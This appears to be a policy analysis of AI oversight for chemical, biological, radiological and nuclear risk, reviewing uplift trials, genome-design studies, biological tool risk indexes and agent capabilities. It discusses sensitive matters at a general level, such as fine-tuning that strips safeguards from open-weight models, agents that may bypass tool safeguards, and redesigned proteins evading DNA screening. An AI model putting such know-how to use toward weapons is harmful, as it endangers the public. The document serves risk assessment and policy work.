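# Which AI models should be overseen for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and with what controls

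## The risk and the points where controls can act

The abbreviation CBRN covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons injure people through the toxic effects of chemicals. Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins that organisms produce, to cause disease or death. Radiological weapons expose people to radiation or contaminate a place with radioactive material, without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release the energy of fission or fusion as blast, heat and radiation. These definitions summarize the ones that *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) adopted to test whether an AI model helps non-experts plan an attack. The paper counted only attacks aimed at 100 casualties or more.

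AI policy covers these weapons because some models can now do part of the work that used to need a scientist, such as explaining a technique or designing a molecule. The worry is that people who mean harm will use a model as a tool, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes CBRN risk the same way. The help a model gives is usually called uplift, meaning how much better a person does a task with the model than with the other resources they already have, such as the internet. A model gives no uplift if it only repeats what a search engine finds in a minute, even if its text looks alarming.

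The danger is still a forecast, and with no record of AI-assisted attacks, anyone writing rules now has to work from tests and expert judgement. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said in October 2026 that he gave bioweapons the most weight of all the ways people could misuse AI, but that this misuse was "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. Steph Guerra, who leads AI and biotechnology work at the research organisation RAND, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but had not yet crossed the "most dangerous thresholds".

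### How the four weapons differ

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, points out that the basic science of nuclear weapons is in the open literature, while the critical design details are classified. The larger barrier is fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, because making it takes vast resources and infrastructure that no model supplies. One weapon can destroy much of a city, but a chatbot does very little to help a small group get one.

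A radiological weapon requires much less science than a nuclear weapon because it doesn't need an explosive chain reaction. An attacker's main problem is obtaining radioactive material or reaching a place that already contains it. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), includes the use of a nuclear facility as a radiological weapon among the risks to prevent. The harm is mostly local, though contamination can last.

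Much of the knowledge behind chemical weapons is old, and chemical data are easier to get than biological data. Bajema and Zarka add that existing methods work well for many traditional agents, so an attacker has little reason to innovate. The obstacles are getting the ingredients in quantity and handling them without being poisoned. The number of victims depends on how much an attacker can make and spread.

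Some pathogens pass from person to person, so a small release of a biological weapon could in principle start a pandemic. Much of the knowledge and equipment needed to make one is also used in ordinary medicine and agriculture, and companies keep making the work cheaper and more automated. But dangerous materials are still tightly controlled, and living organisms are hard to grow, keep alive and disperse.

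Most AI policy work concerns biology, partly because of the possible scale of harm and partly for convenience. The US Department of Homeland Security's office for weapons of mass destruction focused its 2024 study on chemical and biological threats. An official from the office gave two reasons in GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*: AI-driven innovation was further along in those areas, and the Department of Energy was covering radiological and nuclear threats in a separate classified report. VCDNP suggests that AI researchers have discussed nuclear weapons less because progress seems to need nuclear expertise and access to secrets. Funding has also gone to biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million more in commitments from OpenAI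 and Anthropic.

Bajema and Zarka think this attention is out of balance. They argue, in part, that nuclear-armed states are already trying out AI in early warning and targeting, which could escalate a crisis. That risk is serious, but a rule about which models the public may use does not address it. Gupta and colleagues give a better reason to worry about the imbalance. They ran trials across all four domains and confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one. This was a single pre-release evaluation that measured written plans, but an office that tested only for biology would have missed the radiological uplift.

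### From intention to attack

An attack has four broad stages. In planning, the attacker chooses a weapon and target and does any research the weapon needs. In acquisition, they obtain materials and equipment. In production, they make the harmful material and turn it into something usable. In release, they deliver it to the target. The order and content of the stages vary by weapon. For example, the nuclear scenario that Gupta and colleagues gave their participants has transport and a border crossing instead of production.

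An attacker has to get through every stage, and help with one does not carry over to the next. This is the main reason to doubt that a model makes an attack likely just by answering questions well. Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists and summed up their view of AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Between 17 and 53 of the specialists answered most of the core questions, depending on the weapon. For biological weapons, they expected AI to help most in the early stages of research and design. They expected less help in production and weaponisation, where people rely on tacit knowledge, which is skill that comes from practice and cannot be fully written down.

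That survey dates from 2025, and the models have changed since. But a 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares), found that AI mainly helps with digital tasks and that physical execution remains a substantial barrier.

It is less clear how long the barrier will last. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) describes concern in the Homeland Security study about "cloud labs", which customers run remotely and perhaps anonymously. Chan and colleagues describe language models that already direct laboratory robots through parts of an experiment. It is also unclear how much of the barrier is tacit knowledge. Homeland Security News Wire summarises an analysis of transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial, by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, which found that the models often gave novices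 wrong advice. If wrong advice was part of what stopped them, better models will remove that obstacle even if novices gain no tacit knowledge.

### Who might try

Three kinds of actor matter for policy: the novice, the trained individual or group, and the state.

A novice has little or no relevant training. Most worry about chatbots concerns novices, because there are so many of them and because terrorists have long wanted such weapons but found them hard to get, as McCallum noted. Definitions of a novice vary. For chemistry and biology, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in the field and excluded anyone with a finished degree in it, so their "non-expert" is a student rather than an untrained member of the public. Many of the people Bajema and Zarka interviewed were sceptical that novices pose much risk, because someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions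 probably cannot put the answers into practice.

The scepticism is much weaker for trained individuals and groups. Chan and colleagues think people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask sharper questions and tell when an answer is wrong. An organised group can also pool skills and equipment. Bajema and Zarka see the greatest uplift in biology for mid-level actors (scientists who know the field but not how to make a weapon) and for state programmes seeking novel agents. Trials that recruit only people with minimal training provide little evidence about these more skilled users.

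States already have the laboratories and staff. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) cites the huge Soviet bioweapons programme and US concerns about North Korea, Iran, Russia and China, but judges large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It says non-state actors have tried repeatedly, with limited success. A model may add relatively little to what a state can do, but a small gain could matter more when the users have specialist staff and proprietary data. States can also build or adapt their own models. Guerra said in an interview with RAND that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme.

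In each case, the risk depends on intent as well as capability. Bajema and Zarka stress intent, noting that few non-state actors have moved from interest in biological weapons to action, and that conventional weapons are easier to get and to control. This lowers the estimate of how often anyone will try, but it is less reassuring about a pandemic, because a single attempt could be enough to cause one.

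### The models

Two kinds of AI model are relevant to this risk. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task. Most are large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predict or design biological molecules. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) draws a similar distinction: language models can give technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen, while biological design tools can design new proteins and predict how a genetic change will affect an organism.

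Developers can train a chatbot to recognise and decline harmful requests. A biological model mostly takes in sequences or structures, which don't show what the user wants them for, so it has no harmful request to recognise. The two kinds of model are also converging, as Chan and colleagues describe, because a language model can now operate biological software for a user.

Training a model of either kind produces its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users only send it requests and receive answers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change what it does, such as when a hospital adapts a model to read its own records. It usually takes a small fraction of the original effort. Fine-tuning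 and similar changes can also weaken or remove a model's safeguards, and Guerra's team found that doing this to open-weight models was cheap and within reach of many capable actors.

Open release is common among biological tools. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The analysts examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They found no correlation between a tool's openness and its potential for misuse, which suggests that developers were not considering misuse when they decided how to release their tools.

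### Where controls can act

Controls can act on a model at four points: training, the publication of its weights, deployment (the terms on which a provider runs the model for others) and use (who gets access, and for what).

- Controls on training, such as leaving dangerous data out, shape every copy of the model from the start, but they cannot stop someone who holds the weights from adding the missing material later.
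- A decision not to publish the weights keeps all the later controls possible, but it does nothing about models that are already public, and a developer who does publish cannot take the weights back.
- Controls on deployment let a provider filter requests, watch for misuse and tighten its rules after release, but they reach only people who come through its servers.
- Controls on use, such as checks of identity and purpose, can give a vaccine laboratory what an anonymous account may not have, but they are weak against an insider with genuine credentials.

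None of these controls applies to the materials themselves. RAND's strategy against biological attacks, as Guerra describes it, has four layers: managing access to information, keeping materials such as synthetic DNA from bad actors, detecting misuse early, and responding to and attributing attacks to deter future ones. Oversight of models provides most of the first layer and some of the third. How strict that oversight needs to be depends partly on how well other people carry out the rest of the strategy.

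Overseeing harmless models delays useful research and wastes scarce testing effort. Failing to oversee a dangerous model is a mistake that cannot be undone if the model's weights are public by the time anyone notices.

A badly defined risk category can be both too broad and too narrow. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST drafted guidance on generative AI that listed "CBRN information" as a risk. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security objected in its *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* that the phrase included general facts about naturally occurring pathogens that add little to anyone's ability to do harm, but left out automated laboratory equipment that could build a pathogen by itself without giving anyone information. The Center asked NIST to define the risk by capability and treat the four domains separately. It also advised starting with the worst outcomes, which in biology are those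 that could begin a pandemic.

The danger of a capability depends on what it is combined with, so defining the risk by capability does not settle the matter permanently. Chan and colleagues rate protein design as a moderate risk in isolation, and a higher one when the user also has access to DNA synthesis or when the system can carry out experiments by itself. An office's judgment of a model can therefore be correct at release and wrong a year later, even if the model has not changed.

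## What general-purpose models add

Among large language models, only the most capable warrant oversight, and the evidence for overseeing them is less direct than much of the public debate suggests. Novices answer hard biology questions far better with a model's help than with the internet alone. But in the largest public laboratory trial, access to models from mid-2025 made no measurable difference to how many novices finished the work. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and the models it tested are now out of date.

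The early studies of uplift mostly tested planning on paper. In 2024 RAND compared attack plans people wrote with and without a language model, and found no significant difference. OpenAI ran a similar trial that year with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Both studies used models that are long obsolete. Such trials were still rare in July 2025. Of the seven developers covered by Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported one. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. With groups that small, a trial can reliably detect only a very large effect.

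### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested people in the laboratory, with and without large language models (LLMs). Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, so those filters cannot explain the result.

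The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day for eight weeks, on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers chose harmless stand-ins and kept the tasks separate so that nobody made anything dangerous. Participants got goals but no instructions. The researchers decided in advance that the main measure would be whether a person completed the three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used a model.

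Four of the 77 people with models finished (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models doing anything from cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that with so few finishers, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

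Hong and colleagues had planned for many more people to finish, assuming completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group. They recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. The table shows what the trial could detect in theory and with its actual completion rate. "Odds" here means the chance of finishing divided by the chance of not finishing.

| Effect of the models | Finishers without models | Finishers with models | Chance of detecting the effect |
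| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As planned | 18.8% | 40.4% | about 90% |
| Odds tripled | 6.6% | about 17% | 73% |
| Odds doubled | 6.6% | about 12% | 36% |

If the models had doubled a novice's odds of finishing, the trial would have failed to detect it nearly two times in three. Detecting a doubling from this low base would take about 440 people per group, according to the same standard formula that gives about 75 per group for the planned effect.

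The measures of partial progress look better for the models. On the easiest core task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that chance alone would produce about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. However, the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one significant result is weak evidence. More convincingly, the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

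Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an unplanned statistical analysis. The estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI models, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial does not establish that the models helped. It also gives little support to the claim that they transformed what a novice could do in a laboratory.

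The trial covers only part of what an attacker would have to do, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project.

### The computer-based study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in work done entirely on a computer. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written sets, with models for some problems and only the internet for others. The other 47, who had scientific and programming backgrounds, did the coding sets, and each had either models or only the internet throughout.

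With models, the odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper's abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", and other authors have repeated the phrase, but odds are not the same as accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4.

A score of 17% is still low, as the critique *Novice Uplift?* points out, but the tests were hard and the marking was strict. On several sets, an answer counted only if the participant picked every correct statement and no wrong one. Experts did not score well either. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, experts without models scored 22.2%, while novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30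 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

A bigger weakness is that six of the eight benchmarks rely on the same ten people. All participants also knew whether they had a model. Still, the gap is large and appears on seven of the eight benchmarks, so it is hard to dismiss as noise. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty.

### Why the two results differ

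Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study only had to submit answers, while those in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial also had to act on them. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do the work taught them things that text did not.

Novices also get less out of a model than it can provide. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that recent models score 55% to 61% on the virology test by themselves, about twice what novices scored when using models. In August 2026 SecureBio reported that a pre-release model had outscored every expert it was compared with. But experts write these questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may fail to notice that an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more did no better on the easiest core task,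 and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model.

Sometimes the advice itself was bad. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. One core task began with a design choice at a computer. Of the 60 people in the model group who reached that step, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly because they requested the right materials, though many also requested wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a design that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

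On these figures, 31 people failed at the design stage, where a model ought to be most useful, and 17 failed at the bench. The success rate at the bench was 41%, about double what the original count implied. That rate may overstate how well the others would have done there, since people who chose the right design may also have been more careful at the bench. But it weakens the case that a lack of practical skill explains the whole result.

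Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If so, the trial understates what a novice could do now. But their finding is about the quality of advice, and they leave laboratory trials with newer models to future work. Such trials are slow. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and helped set up the original trial, says it took four people's full attention for more than a year. Developers will usually have replaced the models in a trial by the time its results come out, so an office that waits for laboratory proof about current models will fall behind.

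### The argument from tacit knowledge

Many sceptics think information was never the main obstacle. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly beside someone more experienced. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get a basic manual skill right. An attacker also needs materials and equipment, which better advice does not provide.

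Jia, Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic hands-on techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They argue that the simplest route to biological harm needs only the basic skills, so inexperience is a weak defence against it.

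Jia and colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but some of their evidence is weak. For example, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, but those students had teachers and several years to learn. Hong and colleagues' trial offers a partial test. More than half of the internet-only group completed the easiest core task with neither a teacher nor a model, which fits what Jia and colleagues say about basic skills. Only about 6% completed all three core tasks, which fits Olvera's view better, although some of the failures were due to bad design choices. The main question is how much expert judgement an attack needs, and a public trial with harmless materials cannot settle that.

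Biosecurity experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed answers on turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). One of the testers, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said a chatbot had answered questions he had not thought to ask. His alarm deserves some weight, but an expert's impression of an answer does not show what a novice could do with it.

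Models can help people find information that is already public, so the fact that it is public is less reassuring than it sounds. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, contrasts getting a full answer to a typed question with "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces. Zhang and colleagues' results support him. Their control group could use the whole public internet and still got about 5% right. On the one benchmark where models gave no advantage, both groups had received the key scientific paper at the start. That benchmark had other flaws, including a missing part of the instructions, but the result suggests that much of the uplift came from finding the right information.

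### People who already have training

Trained people can make better use of a model's answers than novices can. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI tools have helped researchers in other studies but did little for the novices in theirs.

Neither of the two 2026 studies gave models to experts, so the evidence on experts comes from written tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts' accuracy scores rose by 0.88 points out of 10 with the model and students' scores rose by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic included two biological uplift trials in its April 2026 system card, or test report, for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with models than with the internet alone, but no plan was fully workable. The most important evidence still missing is a laboratory trial with experienced biologists.

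Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help towards known chemical or biological weapons, according to MCNAIR's review of the company's risk assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. The company's assessment concentrates on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work. That priority also makes sense for a government office, because a trained person needs less help to become dangerous. A model could give such a person enough help before any trial with novices detects an effect.

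### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Both of the large 2026 studies were about biology, and their results may not carry over to other weapons. For example, a radiological attack needs little science, so a good plan may remove more of the difficulty than it would for a biological weapon. This is conjecture, but it justifies testing separately whether models help with radiological attacks.

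For chemical weapons, the usual reference case is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the toll as 13 dead and thousands injured, and says several specialists fear that AI could make such attacks easier for similar groups. Because the cult did this without AI, a fair test of a chatbot would compare it with what an organised group can already do, which is a harder standard than what a novice can do with a search engine. The same article cites University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram militants who used several chatbots for tasks that included designing explosive devices. This is evidence of interest in using chatbots for weapons, but explosives are conventional weapons, so it is little evidence of how much chatbots would help with chemical ones.

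The argument that hard-to-get materials limit how much a model can help is strongest for nuclear weapons, which need fissile material. It justifies putting less effort into testing models for nuclear risk than for biological risk, but it rests on the obstacles, not on measurements of how much models help. Public researchers are badly placed to measure that because they cannot check a model's answers against classified designs. An office without access to the classified US report on nuclear threats should ask the agencies that have it before deciding that testing models for nuclear risk can wait.

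## What specialised biological and chemical models add

Policymakers' main worry about chatbots is that they could help more people attempt an attack. The larger worry with specialised models is that they could help trained people make more dangerous weapons. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says that some of these tools may do little to lower the skill an attack requires, but could advance the science enough to make deadlier attacks possible.

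On present evidence, oversight should cover only the small minority of specialised models that predict or improve the traits that make a pathogen dangerous, or that could write the genome of a virus able to infect people, animals or crops. Most of the rest are ordinary research tools. Until recently, specialised models were hard to use, which gave some protection against misuse by amateurs, but AI agents are now reducing that protection.

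### What each kind of model does

| Kind of model | What it contributes | What the user must still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structure prediction (AlphaFold, ESMFold) | Works out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence | Know which protein matters and what its shape implies |
| Protein design (RFdiffusion, ESM3) | Proposes new proteins with a chosen shape or function | Choose the goal, discard poor candidates, make and test the rest |
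| Pathogen-property prediction | Estimates how genetic changes affect traits such as drug resistance | Judge whether the prediction is reliable and confirm it by experiment |
| Genome language models (Evo 1, Evo 2) | Write DNA sequences, from single genes to small genomes | Adapt the model, filter its output, build and test the designs |
| Small-molecule generators | Propose chemical compounds with chosen properties | Find a way to make the compound, get the ingredients, handle it safely |
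| Laboratory agents (CRISPR-GPT, Coscientist) | Plan experiments, run other software and sometimes direct robots | Set the goal, supply equipment and materials, notice mistakes |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, catalogued 1,196 models in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Nearly half are for protein engineering or small-molecule design. Pathogen-property prediction is a smaller class, but Epoch AI singles it out as especially relevant to biosecurity.

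Structure prediction is the weakest candidate for oversight because so much of its output is already public. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, counts about a million computed protein structures available alongside more than 230,000 determined by experiment. Restricting the best model would also be effective only briefly. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025 2026*, an open competitor with comparable abilities appeared six months after AlphaFold 3, using a quarter of the computing.

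Protein design has advanced quickly. Chan and colleagues cite AlphaProteo, a Google DeepMind system whose proteins bound to seven targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than those from earlier methods. Drug developers want strong binding, and it doesn't make a protein a weapon. The security concern is that a designer could keep a harmful protein's function while changing its sequence so much that DNA suppliers' screening misses it. Screening can improve too. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cites tests in which upgraded screening tools caught some of these sequences.

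The best-known warning about small-molecule generators dates from 2022, when Urbina and colleagues used a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead. Within hours, as Chan and colleagues recount, it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, some of them known agents and others new. The experiment showed how similar a search for safe drugs is to a search for poisons. But a list of predictions removes none of the practical obstacles to a chemical weapon. A terrorist group also has little use for thousands of new candidates because, as Bajema and Zarka pointed out, the traditional agents already work. A state that wanted an agent outside the existing control lists would have more reason to be interested.

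### Working genomes from a language model

Genome language models learn patterns from DNA much as chatbots learn them from text. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) reported the first complete genomes designed with such models. They used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

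The team generated thousands of sequences, filtered them and chose 302 to make. It built 285, of which 16 (5.6%) produced working phages. Of the tested designs, 12 of 227 from Evo 1 and 4 of 58 from Evo 2 worked, numbers too small to show that the newer model is better. Seven of the 16 working genomes picked up mutations during construction or first growth, some of which were essential, so only nine worked exactly as designed.

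The working genomes matched their nearest natural relatives at 93.2% to 98.8% of positions, and some differed by more than a hundred mutations. King and colleagues estimated that if the mutations had been random, only 2.3% of genomes with up to 25 protein-altering changes would have worked. Three of the five such designs they tested worked. With 25 to 50 such changes, the expected rate was close to zero, but 11 of 42 designs worked. The samples are small, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by chance, so the models had learned something about which changes a phage can tolerate.

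A mixture of the new phages also overcame two bacterial strains that had become resistant to the natural phage, while a comparable mixture of natural phages failed. This is promising for treating resistant infections. It also shows that evolution can build on the variety in model-written designs, even when no single design overcomes the resistance.

A novice with a copy of Evo 2 would not have come close to producing 16 working phages. The team had to train the models further on related phages and develop a laboratory method for testing hundreds of designs. It also had to write its own gene-finding software, because none of six standard programs could find all the genes in the phage it used as a template.

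The experiment is weak evidence about human pathogens, partly because of the virus it used as a template. That virus has only 11 genes, and scientists have studied it for decades. In Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, the senior researcher, Brian Hie, explains that this history let the team see how novel the mutations were. The virus was also a safe choice because it is a phage, and phages do not infect people.

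The phage designs were also unusually easy to test. A culture of bacteria shows within hours whether a design works, so a 5.6% success rate is usable. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a new virus would spread between people, so an attacker who needed hundreds of attempts would have no practical way to tell which ones had worked.

A dangerous human virus also needs much more than a working genome. Chan and colleagues list traits such as transmissibility, virulence and escape from immunity, and they found no published study that used AI to design a new human pathogen and showed that it worked. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, concluded that biological models have limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. Evo 2 is further limited here because its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its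 training data.

A few years ago models could design single proteins, and now they can design a small virus. An office should pay attention to the next genome model trained on human or animal viruses. Restricting the design of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, would give up a promising line of medicine and add very little security.

### Which tools rate as dangerous

More than a thousand specialised tools are in circulation, so an office has to decide which to look at first. The most systematic attempt to rank them is the Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Chan and colleagues' figures on open tools come from the same work. The team searched for tools in eight categories, shortlisted 57, assessed their misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the results into one score (Zakaria, 2026, *Global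 Risk Index*).

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools (23%) Red, meaning high concern. Several of those could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Another 15 (26%) were rated Amber, meaning they should be assessed case by case, and the other 29 needed no immediate action.

The 23% figure covers only 57 advanced tools that the researchers picked out, though people sometimes quote it as if it described biological AI in general. The share among the other thousand or so tools could be very different. The share of dangerous tools that are fully open, 61.5%, is also uncertain because it represents only eight tools out of 13. If one of the eight had been closed, the figure would have been 54%. It may also be partly circular. Availability is part of the assessment, so if easy access raises a tool's score, open tools are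 more likely to end up in the Red group.

The index is better for deciding what to test than for deciding what to restrict. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model* argues that catalogues in general can record a model's size, openness and safeguards without revealing what it enables, and that few researchers have published direct measurements of dangerous capability. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the public version of the index also does not name the 57 tools. Withholding the names is a sensible precaution, but a regulator can't work from an anonymous list. RAND plans to give governments fuller assessments through a continuously updated observatory, so an office should ask for access before commissioning its own survey.

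### How many have safeguards

Few specialised models have a documented safeguard. Epoch AI found one for 3.2% of the models in its database, which includes the leading general-purpose models. The share was 95% among those leading models and 1.4%, or about 17 models, among the rest. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes Epoch AI's previous count, which covered more than 360 models and put the share below 3%. The two databases cover different periods and kinds of model, so the figures don't show a trend.

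The 1.4% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because many of these models predict things like how strongly a drug binds to its target, and it is hard to say what a safeguard on them would be for. A count based on published papers will also miss precautions that developers took but did not write up. However, Epoch AI did not check whether the safeguards work, so the share of models with effective ones could be lower.

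More troubling, only 2.5% of the models in the same database had a documented risk assessment before release. Leading general-purpose models account for 60% of those, leaving about a dozen specialised ones. A developer can reasonably conclude that a protein model needs no safeguard, but almost no developers have published any sign that they considered the question.

Oversight may not have to cover every developer separately. About one in five models in the database is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, and 58 of them build on one family of protein models, ESM-2. Checking a new base model before release would therefore cover part of what people later build from it, though a later developer can add abilities that the base model lacked. ESM-2 is already public, so a pre-release check could only work for its successors.

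### Agents that operate the tools

Specialists built most of these tools for other specialists. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a user often has to pick the right tool, work from a command line, prepare the inputs, write scripts, interpret technical output and connect several programs. This difficulty has been an unintended safeguard. An agent, meaning a language model that can plan, run software and act on the results, may be able to do much of this work for the user.

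Some of the evidence comes from systems that are already old. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, an agent system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. They also report that every agent tested on ABC-Bench, a set of biology tasks, beat the median human expert, including at DNA design and laboratory automation. In three follow-up experiments, a small OpenAI model from 2025 wrote scripts that correctly ran a laboratory robot.

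In a June 2026 RAND test cited by the Frontier Model Forum, agents could already handle the first steps of choosing and operating several biological tools. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes researchers giving high-level directions to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which then write and debug the code for biological design software. In August, Axios reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets. Chan and colleagues describe the design work as autonomous and say that experiments confirmed the results. Anthropic evidently takes the risk seriously, because it does not make this kind of ability generally available in its most capable model.

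These results show that an agent can replace much of the skill needed to run the software, but not that it can replace the user's judgement. Scientists chose the problems in these demonstrations and had working laboratories to test the answers, and in Claude's case the developer was reporting on its own product. A study could settle the question by giving novices an agent and a set of biological tools, then physically testing whether their harmless designs worked.

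The design errors in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial hint at what such a study might find. An agent that selected and ran the right software might have saved many participants from these errors, but it would not have helped those who failed at the laboratory work.

Agents also weaken the case for relying on controls built into each tool. The Frontier Model Forum warns in a brief that agents may bypass a tool's safeguards or approximate a restricted tool from public material. If so, the agent is the better place for oversight. A handful of companies run the most capable hosted agents, while universities all over the world produce most of the specialised tools. The Forum's members are AI developers, so they have no commercial reason to draw this kind of attention to their own products. But much of the brief is about what agents "may" do, and it contains few measurements.

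An office should therefore test a general-purpose model both on its own and with biological tools attached. A chatbot that gives mediocre answers about protein design may do far better once it can run a protein-design program. Controls on agents will hinder some legitimate work, though. The researchers NTI interviewed suggested that existing safeguards often do.

### The case for leaving most tools alone

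Many people who build biological tools think that calls to restrict the tools go further than the evidence supports. Rivera, writing for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, concludes that managed access, in which a provider checks who is using a tool, is probably not appropriate for current ones. He gives three main reasons. Nobody has told developers clearly which threats they are supposed to prevent, so they can't know which tools to restrict or whom to refuse. Restrictions would also stop other researchers from improving the tools. And the academic groups that make most of the tools could not afford to run a controlled service.

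At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued that a design on a computer is harmless until someone makes the molecule, and that finding a design that works takes extensive physical testing. On this view, money for oversight would be better spent on screening orders for synthetic DNA, since almost every biological design has to pass through that stage.

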